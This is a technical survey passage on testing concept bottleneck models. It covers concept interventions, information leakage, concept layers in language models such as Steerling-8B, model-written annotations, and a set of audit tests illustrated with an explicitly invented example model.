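A successful intervention is weak evidence of **recognition**. A full intervention on an independently trained model without a residual pathway provides no evidence of it, while an intervention provides some indirect evidence if the predictor learned from the encoder's own values. A helpful edit can even be evidence against recognition. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* describes an image that the model misclassified as a barbershop because the concept "a sign that says barbershop" was strongly active, although the image contained no such sign. Setting the concept's value to zero corrected the answer, which shows that the model used the concept sensibly but had detected it wrongly.

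One study does link recognition to successful interventions. *SL-CBM* (2026) trains concepts to depend on the relevant parts of the image and compares the resulting model with two others on CUB. Corrections improved this model but made the other two worse. The paper concludes that interventions can do harm when a model has not learned its concepts faithfully.

That may be right, but the three models compared differ in other ways too. The comparison also corrects up to 110 concepts, nearly all of the usual 112. At that point the encoder contributes almost nothing, so the remaining differences must come from the task predictors or the numbers written in. One of the two models that got worse was a post-hoc bottleneck model. The predictor in this type of model normally receives unbounded scores, so exact annotation values may have been unlike the inputs it was trained on.

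A successful intervention best supports the claim that the task predictor uses the concepts as labeled. If true values improve the answers and the same values assigned to the wrong concepts do not, the predictor must depend on which value belongs to which label. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* tests this with shuffled edits. A model with a good predictor would pass even if its encoder produced noise, so the test shows how the predictor uses concept values, not whether the encoder recognizes the concepts. Deliberately wrong values provide further evidence. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* found that models whose internal evidence for each concept was better aligned and more concentrated gained more from correct edits and lost more from incorrect ones.

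The evidence from a successful intervention covers only the concepts and combinations that someone edited. On CUB, majority voting on the concept labels also lets a predictor treat the full list as a code for the species. Improvement after a few edits is therefore better evidence that the predictor uses the concepts sensibly than perfect accuracy after editing all of them.

A successful intervention gives almost no support for **exclusivity**. In an ordinary bottleneck model, a full intervention removes both the encoder's mistakes and any extra information. If the mistakes lower accuracy by 12 points and the extra information raises it by 5, correcting every concept raises accuracy by 7 points, so the curve still rises despite the leak. In models with residual pathways or concept vectors, the extra information can remain after the edit, which makes benign leakage possible.

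Leakage can improve the response to edits. In a concept embedding model, each concept has two vectors, and an edit selects the one that matches the annotation. If the model is trained with such edits, it can learn to put more information about the answer into the matching vector than into the other. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it on CUB and a synthetic dataset, but not on three others, and it was stronger in models trained with more edits. In a model with this leakage, entering "black wings" for a crow helps partly because it selects a vector with more information about crows, so some of the improvement comes from the leakage.

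## Concept interventions in language and multimodal models

Concepts in text, such as "good service" or "risk", are harder to check than a visual concept such as a black wing, which a birder can usually confirm by looking. Generated text also usually has no single correct answer to compare it with. Researchers have still built concept layers into text classifiers, text generators and models that take both images and text. The annotations often come from another model, and sometimes a model is also used to evaluate the results.

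### Correcting a restaurant review

In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) added a concept layer to language models such as BERT and GPT-2. The language model turns a restaurant review into a vector, a small layer turns the vector into one value per concept, and a linear predictor turns those values into a star rating. Each concept, such as "Food" or "Service", can be negative, unknown or positive. To set a concept to one of these states, a program changes its value to the 5th, 50th or 95th percentile, respectively, of that concept's values in training.

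This is the percentile rule from the bird models with a third level, "unknown", set to the 50th percentile. Rare values cause the same problem as before, and "unknown" can cause another. About 25% of the reviews are negative about the food, 21% are unknown and 54% are positive. If the encoder ranks them all correctly, the 50th percentile falls among the positive reviews, so entering "unknown" sets the concept to a mildly positive value.

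People had annotated four concepts for the restaurant reviews and four for a set of film reviews. Tan and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-4, suggest further concepts and annotate the reviews. They also checked its annotations of the original concepts against the human ones. The last column shows how often a program would agree with people if it always gave the most common value.

| Concept | ChatGPT | Most common value |
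|---|---|---|
| Food | 77.9% | 40.8% |
| Service | 78.7% | 48.2% |
| Ambiance | 69.2% | 65.2% |
| Noise | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Acting | 73.0% | 38.0% |
| Storyline | 64.0% | 40.0% |
| Emotional arousal | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Cinematography | 66.5% | 59.0% |

For "Noise", always answering "unknown" would have been slightly better. Current models probably annotate more accurately than GPT-4 did in 2023. The comparison is still worth making for each concept, because overall agreement can hide a failure like this one.

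Errors in the annotations also limit what concept accuracy can show. The BERT version matched 94% of the restaurant annotations, which came partly from people and partly from ChatGPT. If a model matches 94% of a set of annotations that agree with people 78% of the time, it can agree with people at most 84% of the time.

Entering the annotated values made the predicted star ratings substantially more accurate, and entering random values made them less accurate. This is reasonable evidence that the predictor uses the concept values. It is weaker evidence that the concepts mean their labels, because only ChatGPT annotated six of the ten restaurant concepts. If ChatGPT infers a good ambiance from a customer's general enthusiasm, entering "positive" for ambiance will help predict the rating even if the customer never mentioned the ambiance.

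Tan and colleagues describe a case in which a person checked ChatGPT's corrections. A bakery review with a target rating of four stars mentioned a huge line at lunchtime. The model predicted five stars and labeled both waiting time and waiting area "unknown". ChatGPT changed waiting time to negative and waiting area to positive, and the prediction fell to four. The person then changed waiting area back to "unknown", and the prediction stayed at four. The improved rating therefore did not reveal that one of ChatGPT's two corrections had replaced a right value with a wrong one.

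### Annotations that depend on the answer

Asking a large language model about every concept in every review is expensive. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, instead had ChatGPT suggest concepts for each class, such as "Overpriced" for negative reviews on Yelp. An embedding model, which turns text into vectors, then scored how similar each review was to each concept.

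Sun and colleagues next set a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT had suggested that concept for a class other than the review's true one. This raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% of an ordinary network. But a positive review that complains about the price now gets a zero for "Overpriced". Any score above zero also reveals the class, so a full intervention could succeed even if the labels were meaningless, as on CUB.

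Sun and colleagues switched "Overpriced" off for every review, which changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 2,162 of these reviews, or 79%, as strongly implying that something was overpriced. This suggests that "Overpriced" makes the classifier's predictions more negative, as it should. The 79% would be more informative alongside the rate for negative reviews whose predictions did not change, since complaints about price may be common in negative reviews generally. The other 564 reviews are worth reading because switching the concept off changed their predictions even though the language model found no strong sign of overpricing in the text.

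### Images and text in one concept layer

In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) classify news articles from a photograph and a short abstract. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, turns the photograph and the abstract into one vector each. The concept layer takes the two vectors joined together and produces 195 concept values, such as one for "athletic performance". For each class, the task predictor passes each concept value through a learned curve and adds up the results. The curves allow a concept's effect to level off at high values, which is impossible with a linear predictor.

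Moreau and colleagues treat interventions as "an operational test of faithfulness" and, like Parisini and colleagues, take worse results after correction as a sign of leakage. To reduce leakage, they add a training loss that penalizes any difference between the predicted and annotated concepts in how much they reveal about the class. The table compares their model with three others on four categories of news, using Parisini and colleagues' concepts-task score to measure leakage.

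| Model | Accuracy, no edits | Leakage | Concept error (RMSE) | Accuracy as concepts are corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreau and colleagues' model | 97.7% | 0.005 | 0.079 | Rises consistently |
| Independent training | 97.3% | 0.027 | 0.045 | Rises, levels off, then falls slightly |
| CT-CBM | 98.3% | 0.377 | 0.296 | Falls |
| Label-free | 98.1% | 0.388 | 1.806 | Hardly changes |

CT-CBM selects concepts that are easy to detect and uses a residual pathway only during training. Its result fits the leakage account, but the label-free model leaks slightly more and corrections barely harmed it. Moreau and colleagues attribute this to its large concept error. The label-free model learns its concepts with a cosine-based loss, which ignores the overall scale of the values, so some of the error may be a difference in units. If so, the edits may have inserted values too small to affect its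 predictor much. All four models also had little room to improve, since each classified over 97% of articles correctly without edits.

The more serious problem is how the true values were set. Claude 4.5 Sonnet suggested the concepts, and each article's annotation for a concept is the sum of two similarity scores, one between the concept's name and the photograph and one between the name and the abstract. Moreau and colleagues call the edits expert corrections, but no expert supplied them, and it is hard to see how a person could decide that an article should score 0.43 for "athletic performance". Because the scores are added, an article with sport only in the photograph can also get the same value as one with sport only in the abstract.

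Model-written scores can themselves contain leakage. Early in training, the predicted values for "athletic performance" separated articles on food, music and technology, although the concept should hardly matter for any of them. Later the values for the three groups nearly merged, which Moreau and colleagues take as a sign of success. But if the similarity scores themselves were slightly higher for food than for technology, the leakage measure would count that difference as part of the concept, the new loss would train the model to preserve it, and an intervention would restore it. Accuracy could then rise and measured leakage could be zero even though the concept's value helped to identify articles about food.

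### Editing a text generator

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and no short list of concepts determines the next token. Sun and colleagues therefore place a layer of unnamed units beside the concept layer in Llama 3 8B, an open model. A final linear layer uses both layers to score every possible next token.

To keep the model from relying on this residual pathway and ignoring the named concepts, they train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed units. They simultaneously train those units to make the classifier give each concept the same probability. They discard the classifier after training. The method targets information that this linear classifier can find, so the unnamed units may still contain traces of the concepts.

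For the intervention, a program sets one concept to 100 and the others to 0, and the model writes 100 tokens without a prompt. A separate fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier then determines whether the text belongs to the chosen class. The steerability score is the share of texts that do. If the edits had no effect, the score would be at the chance rate, provided every class is the target equally often.

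| Dataset | Concepts | Chance | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, film reviews | 2 | 50% | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 50% | 69% | 95% |
| AG News | 4 | 25% | 52% | 85% |
| DBpedia, encyclopedia topics | 14 | 7% | 21% | 76% |

Sun and colleagues describe the scores without adversarial training as close to random, but the last two are higher than that. Adversarial training still improved the scores substantially. The concept units recognized the topic of existing text about equally well with and without it, with an accuracy of about 99% on DBpedia, so accurate recognition did not ensure that the generator used the concepts.

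The "sport" unit could pass this test even if it had learned only a list of words common in sports reports. Because the final layer is linear, holding the unit at 100 changes a given token's score by the same amount at every step, whatever the model has written so far. If that made the listed words more likely, they would steer the rest of the text and satisfy a topic classifier. A tester could also repeat the edit with values typical of real sports reports instead of the fixed 100.

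A chatbot built the same way has one pair of units that detects whether a user's request is benign or harmful, and a separate pair that controls whether the reply is benign or toxic. Detection was 99.96% accurate, and edits to the reply units succeeded 91% of the time. These edits do not test the detection units, so their success is not evidence about those units.

### Named concepts in a large language model

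In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents it as able to trace any token it generates to concepts that people can understand. The model fills in masked tokens in blocks, and its concept layer splits each internal vector h into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual.

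The model has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones, which it learns without annotations. The residual is the part of h that the named and unnamed concepts don't account for. A token's score is linear in h, so the score splits exactly into contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual.

This layer blocks no information, because the residual makes up any difference between the other parts and the original vector. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* therefore overstates what the layer does when it describes it as a bottleneck that forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts. Training randomly drops some of the residual to discourage the model from relying on it. When Guide Labs removed the residual entirely from a smaller test model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, was about 31% instead of 36%,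 so they kept it. These details come from the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

The report measures how much of a prediction the concepts account for as

(|named| + |unnamed|) ÷ (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|),

where each term is a contribution to the token's score. The average for the finished model is 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for the residual. The measure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it would be the same if the named ones contributed 80% or 1%. Each prediction uses at most 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones. Some of the unnamed concepts can be interpreted afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives British spelling and broken Unicode as examples. But those interpretations need testing of their own.

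A commenter in *Steerling-8B*, a forum thread about the release, worried that training activations to match labeled concepts could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect. The additive design partly addresses this concern because a named concept's contribution is part of the token's score, but that contribution may be too small to matter.

Guide Labs' program adds a concept's direction to the internal vectors in several layers before the concept layer, whereas the interventions on birds and knees overwrite the concept's value. Guide Labs' edit can therefore also change the unnamed concepts and the residual, so the effect on the text may not come from the named concept alone.

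To measure the effect, Guide Labs had the model write 128 tokens from a fixed prompt for each of 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model then scored each text from 0 to 2 on both how clearly it expressed the concept and its quality.

| Model and method | Concept score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no edit | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| After pretraining, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
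| After pretraining, concept edited | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After further training, concept edited | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The edits had an effect, since unedited text almost never expressed the chosen concept. Edited text expressed it slightly more strongly than prompted text did, but was worse in quality. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts stayed inactive in the concept layer at any edit strength, even though the program added each concept's own direction. The model detects a concept with one set of parameters and expresses it with another, and pretraining never required the second set to activate the first.

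Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to added concept directions. One loss rewarded a concept's activation when the program added its direction, and another rewarded words that are unusually common in text annotated with the concept. The model's later success partly reflects this training, as with the networks that Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned to respond to corrections. But in a smaller comparison, the steering phases raised the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24, and quality from 0.99 to 1.14. Most of the rise in the concept score from 1.07 to 1.25 therefore probably came from the rest of the extra training.

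### When the annotator is also the judge

Steerling's concepts began as short tags that Mistral Small 3.1, a language model, wrote for 44 million passages. A program grouped the tags, and Mistral Small named the groups. The same model also scored the edited text. If it tags any mention of money as "investing", Steerling will learn to do the same. An edit to "investing" might then produce advice on household budgets, and Mistral Small would give it the top score. Using a different model as the judge would help, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so people should score at least a sample.

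Guide Labs showed people words typical of the passages annotated with a concept and asked them to rate how well different names for the concept fitted, from 1 to 5. The model-written names averaged 3.98, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. This is good evidence that the names describe the annotated passages, but it doesn't test what activates the concept inside Steerling.

Names borrowed from different but similar concepts still averaged 2.72, which suggests that the boundaries between concepts are vague. When Steerling answered a question about putting all one's savings into a single stock, its leading concepts included "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Retail Speculative Trading". A paragraph of general financial advice would express all three to some degree. If an edit to "Retail Speculative Trading" produces that paragraph, a judge who sees only the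 target name may count it as a success. A stricter test would show the judge the text without the target name and have the judge choose between several similar names.

*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) estimates how uncertain each model-written annotation is, with statistical guarantees, and accounts for that uncertainty when training the bottleneck model. This could reduce the influence of unreliable annotations, but an intervention still has to set the concept to some value, and an uncertain annotation is a poor standard for deciding whether the model was wrong.

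## Tests to run alongside interventions

Some edits and photographs can reveal a bad concept that an ordinary intervention curve would not. The five tests below are ordered roughly from least to most work. The first two reuse the annotations and code of an ordinary intervention, the third may require retraining, and the last two need new images.

| Test | Claim it bears on | Result that counts against the label |
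|---|---|---|
| Enter wrong values | Use | Wrong values hurt no more than correct ones |
| Edit values that are already right | Exclusivity | Answers change |
| Edit a control concept that has no bearing on the task | Use, exclusivity | The control matters as much as the real concept |
| Change the photograph | Recognition, exclusivity | The value misses a change in the feature, or follows a change in something else |
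| Break the usual correlations | Recognition | Concept accuracy falls sharply |

### Wrong values

If the task predictor uses "black wings" as the label suggests, entering the opposite of the annotation should make its predictions less accurate. Entering white wings for a crow should also shift its predictions toward species that look like a crow with white wings, not just toward any other species. The program should replace one wing colour with another instead of only switching black off, because a bird with no wing colour is unlike anything in the training data, and accuracy might fall for that reason alone.

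A fall in accuracy after setting a concept to the wrong value means little unless it is compared with the result of setting that concept to its true value. In the model that uses leaked information to tell crows from grackles, setting "black wings" to 0 cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%, but so does setting it to the true value of 1. The useful figure is the difference between the two results, which is zero here.

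*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* makes both kinds of edit on CUB, AwA2 and CelebA. It compares an ordinary bottleneck model, a concept embedding model and a third model trained so that its filters (small pattern detectors) form groups that respond alike. It gives each model an "integrity" score, which is high when each group of filters serves mainly one concept and each concept relies mainly on one group. On CUB, the three models score 0.50, 0.36 and 0.62, respectively.

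The third model lost more accuracy than the concept embedding model when every concept was set to a wrong value, and it gained nearly as much as the ordinary model when the values were correct. The paper suggests that less information bypasses the concepts in the third model, but warns that responsiveness does not directly measure leakage. The crow-and-grackle model, for example, leaks and still responds strongly to edits. Each curve also comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the differences.

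Researchers disagree about whether a model should resist wrong values. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) counts resistance as a strength, because even experts make mistakes. In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found a drawback to training these models to respond to edits. Accuracy dropped drastically after only a handful of wrong values, especially when the learned policy chose which concepts to edit.

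A clinic may well want a model that resists mistakes, but a tester needs to know why it resists them. Several correct concepts can legitimately outweigh a wrong one, such as when every feature except the wings indicates a crow. To rule this out, the tester can use only photographs for which changing the concept should change the answer. If the model still gives the original answer, it is probably using information from somewhere other than the concept values.

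### Values that are already right

Replacing a correctly predicted concept value with its annotation should not change the answer. To check this, the tester selects photographs for which the encoder's value rounds to the annotation, enters the annotation and counts how many answers change. If some do, either the old value held extra information or the new one was unlike the values the predictor was trained on. Repeating the edit with typical values helps distinguish these explanations. The test can also expose mistakes in the editing procedure. Shin and colleagues used it to show the harm from setting the values for invisible parts to zero.

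Skirzyński and colleagues' rounding control is a variant of this test that includes wrong predictions as well as right ones. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from rounding and from using true values on the robots the researchers edited.

| Model | Own predictions, rounded | True values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.0 | +25.4 | 25.4 |
| Concept embedding | −16.4 | +18.0 | 34.4 |
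| ProbCBM | −15.3 | +3.2 | 18.5 |
| Energy-based | −11.2 | −1.6 | 9.6 |
| Bottleneck with concepts written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 | 0.0 |

The first four models had the right list of concepts. The last column separates the benefit of true values from the harm done by overwriting. ProbCBM seems to use its concepts more than its 3.2-point gain from an ordinary intervention suggests, because overwriting alone lowers its score by 15.3 points and true values then raise that lower score by 18.5. In the last row, true values did no better than the model's own predictions, so the result provides no evidence that the predictor uses those concepts as labeled.

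Skirzyński and colleagues also corrected concepts on photographs of 25 CUB species, but they do not report a no-change test for them. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% when humans had annotated the concepts, but cut it from 84.8% to 44.5% when CLIP had. The corrections therefore harmed the model that was far more accurate without them. Each result comes from a single run, though the gap between them is large.

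### Control concepts and meaningless labels

A control concept shows the effect of editing by itself. The tester adds a concept with coin-flip annotations, or a real one that should not matter, such as whether the photograph is wider than it is tall. The tester trains the model with this extra concept, then edits the concept in the same way as the others. If edits to "black wings" help no more than edits to the control, they provide no evidence that the predictor uses that concept. If rounding the control's value lowers accuracy, the predictor was getting information from a unit that should contain none.

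The tester can also replace the whole list of concepts. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) gave some linear bottleneck models random strings of letters as concepts and gave others terms from Roman law. Both kinds of model classified over 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

Simple algebra explains the result. Write h(x) for the features that a pretrained network computes from the image. A linear concept layer multiplies them by a matrix W_c, and a linear task predictor multiplies the result by W_f, so the class scores are

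W_f W_c h(x) = W h(x),

where W is a single matrix. If there are enough concepts for W_c to preserve the information in h(x), then W_f can make W equal to the classifier that someone would have trained without any concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that this works even when W_c is random. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that learned concept layers were only marginally more accurate than random ones of the same size.

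Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step to the encoder so that the choice of concepts affects accuracy. They also argue that researchers should routinely compare relevant concept lists with irrelevant ones. The comparison is an easy precaution for anyone using a linear encoder, though it tests the list as a whole more than any one label.

Nonsense labels can also reveal a fault in the annotations. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced every concept name in an existing model with random text. In that model, an object detector looks for each concept only in images of the classes assigned to that concept. A positive annotation therefore reveals information about the class even when the concept's name is random, and the model could classify images correctly from only one or two nonsense concepts. An intervention that entered these annotations would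 probably succeed too. Checking for every concept in every image avoids this problem.

### Changing the photograph

Editing a concept value bypasses the encoder, so a test of whether the encoder recognizes the concept has to change the input. Repainting a crow's wings white in the image should lower the value of "black wings", while changing only the sky behind the bird should leave it the same.

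*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind, built with an image generator. Its 38,400 images show birds from 33 CUB species, each with one feature replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. The encoder should detect the new feature and no longer detect the old one. People detected the new feature 94.0% of the time and correctly judged the old one absent 96.8% of the time.

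| Encoder | Detects the new feature | Drops the old one | Average of the two | Concept accuracy on ordinary CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46% | 96.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44% | 96.9% |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 100.0% | 50% | 79.4% |
| Concept embedding | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66% | 81.3% |

Bader and colleagues stress that every encoder detected the new feature less often than random guessing would. The average of the two columns is a fairer comparison, because an encoder that always answers "absent" gets 0% in the first and 100% in the second. The separate networks almost always answered "absent". By this measure, the concept embedding model is better than chance, while the two ordinary bottleneck models are slightly worse, despite their concept accuracies of nearly 97%.

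In one example, a model assigned the modified blue jay exactly the concepts listed for a normal blue jay. Training on majority votes rewards this, but the independent model detected even fewer of the new features (32.8%) when trained on separate annotations for each photograph. The generated images may be unfamiliar to the encoders in other ways, though people could interpret them easily.

The test should also change something irrelevant to the concept. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) covered either the part of the image that a concept describes or a part that belongs to an unrelated concept, then measured the average change in the concept's value. In COCO, one of their datasets, the images show everyday scenes and the concepts are objects such as bowls.

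| Images | Relevant part covered | Unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| COCO | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 |

On CUB, the choice of which part to cover hardly affected the results. In one photograph, covering the tail did not change the tail-colour prediction. The averages include absent concepts, whose values should stay near zero, so even a good encoder would score well below 1. In the images of shapes, each position holds either a square or a triangle, so half of the concepts are always absent and 0.500 is about what a good encoder would score. A tester can get a clearer result by covering only features that are present.

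The model that did so well on shapes failed another test, in which researchers left the part of the image relevant to a concept untouched and searched for the changes elsewhere that would most alter the concept's value. The value moved by 1.0, the largest change possible. The average change across all models of this kind was at least 0.4, although every model had perfect concept accuracy. These changes are artificial, so they matter most if someone might tamper with the images. Covering parts of the image is probably a better guide for ordinary photographs.

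Removing the background is a simpler version of the same test. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, it reduced the ordinary model's concept accuracy on CUB from 90.8% to 85.3% and its task accuracy from 65.3% to 36.0%. Concept accuracy can hide failures to detect concepts, because most attributes are absent from most birds and an encoder can score well by usually answering "absent". The separate networks in Bader and colleagues' test had a concept accuracy of 79.4% but almost never detected a new feature. Testers should therefore report each concept's accuracy separately for photographs where it is present and where it is absent.

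### Robots with known parts

Synthetic data lets the tester redraw an image with only one feature changed. Skirzyński and colleagues' benchmark has 7,680 robots, each a combination of nine body parts, in 71 colour schemes. Its public code lets the user control how visible each part is, how common it is and how much it affects the answer.

The benchmark can also show when a concept list cannot describe new cases. The robots' feet come in ten types, five pointy and five flat, and the answer depends on whether they are pointy. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a model on six types, with a separate concept for each. All six concepts are false for a robot with one of the other four types, so correct edits cannot indicate that its feet are pointy. After full correction, the model gave the right answer for 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. With a single concept for pointy feet, the figures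 were 91% and 93%.

A large gain can be misleading. In another of their experiments, the researchers forced the predictor to give zero weight to "has knees", which the encoder could only guess, and the gain from correcting every concept fell from about 8 points to between 1 and 2. Most of the original gain therefore came from correcting guesses.

Synthetic tests are best for comparing training methods. If a method produces sound concepts on robots, that is a reason to try it on birds, but the resulting bird model still needs its own tests.

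### Breaking the usual correlations

Koh and colleagues created the TravelingBirds dataset in 2020 by cutting the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. During training, each species had its own type of background, so every robin might appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled the pairings, so the robins might all appear on grass. The table compares errors on this test with errors on ordinary CUB photographs.

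| Model | Task error, CUB | Task error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, CUB | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The bottleneck models did better than the ordinary network on the new backgrounds. Koh and colleagues attribute this to several species sharing each concept, so that it appears with several kinds of background and the encoder is less likely to rely on any one of them. This protection is probably weakest for rare concepts. An attribute that holds for only 10 species appears with only 10 kinds of background, and an encoder could learn to recognize those instead of the attribute.

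The concept errors are about twice as high as on CUB. With 112 concepts, an error of 7.2% means about eight wrong values per photograph, compared with about four at 3.4%. The comparison is imperfect because the models for the two datasets also trained on different images. A tester who builds a similar dataset should keep a second test set with the original pairing of species and places, so that the two test sets differ only in the pairing.

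Each concept's accuracy is the result to examine, rather than the intervention curve. In a model without a residual pathway, backgrounds that cause encoder errors only increase the gain from a full intervention.

### A worked audit of an invented model

The model and results below are invented, and the figures are calculated from the description. Black wings, a hooked beak and webbed feet each occur in half of the birds, independently of each other, and the answer is "yes" if a bird has at least two of them. The task predictor answers "yes" when

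black wings + 1.5 × hooked beak + webbed feet − 1.75

is above zero. This gives the right answer for every combination of true values. The encoder handles the three concepts differently:

- "Black wings" is sound. Its value is 0 or 1 and is right 95% of the time, with random mistakes.
- "Hooked beak" leaks. The encoder reads the beak correctly 80% of the time, but the value also depends on the right answer. If the encoder reads the beak as hooked, the value is 1.3 when the right answer is "yes" and 0.7 when it is "no". Otherwise, it is 0.3 or −0.3.
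- "Webbed feet" responds to a correlated cue. Its value is 1 if the background is water and 0 if it is land, which matches the bird's feet in 80% of the photographs.

The encoder's mistakes on the three concepts are independent. Without edits, the model gets 8,515 of 10,000 test photographs right on average. The first three rows of results show how each edit changes that number.

| Test | Black wings | Hooked beak | Webbed feet |
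|---|---|---|---|
| Enter correct values | +85 | +285 | +385 |
| Enter wrong values | −1,615 | −3,565 | −1,540 |
| Round the model's own values to 0 or 1 | 0 | −485 | 0 |
| Concept accuracy, ordinary photographs | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Concept accuracy after changing the feature in the photograph | 95% | 80% | 20% |
| Shift in the value after switching between water and land | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shift in the value after changing another feature so that the right answer changes | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
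| Concept accuracy when water and webbed feet are unrelated | 95% | 80% | 50% |

The ordinary intervention, in the first row, ranks the sound concept, "black wings", last. Correcting it helps least because the encoder seldom gets it wrong. Concept accuracy puts "black wings" first but doesn't separate the other two. It would even favour "webbed feet" if the background matched the feet in 99% of the test photographs.

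Setting any of the three concepts to its correct value raises accuracy, and setting it to a wrong value lowers accuracy, so the predictor uses each concept in the right direction. As a control, the tester could add a concept annotated by coin flip. If the predictor gave that concept zero weight, editing it would not change the predictions.

Rounding flags only "hooked beak", where it produces 485 fewer right answers even though the encoder's reading of the beak stays the same in every photograph. Replacing the rounded values with the typical values of 0.95 and 0.05 causes the same loss, so the loss is not due to unfamiliar numbers. The gain of 285 from the ordinary intervention therefore combines a loss of 485 from erasing the extra information with a gain of 770 from correcting the misread beaks. Repainting the wings in a photograph also shifts the beak value, which is further evidence of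 the leak.

Changing the photograph reveals the problem with "webbed feet", because the concept's value depends on the background rather than the feet. Rounding doesn't reveal it, because the value is already 0 or 1. When water and webbed feet are unrelated, the concept's accuracy falls to chance, but the gain from correcting it grows from 385 photographs to about 960.
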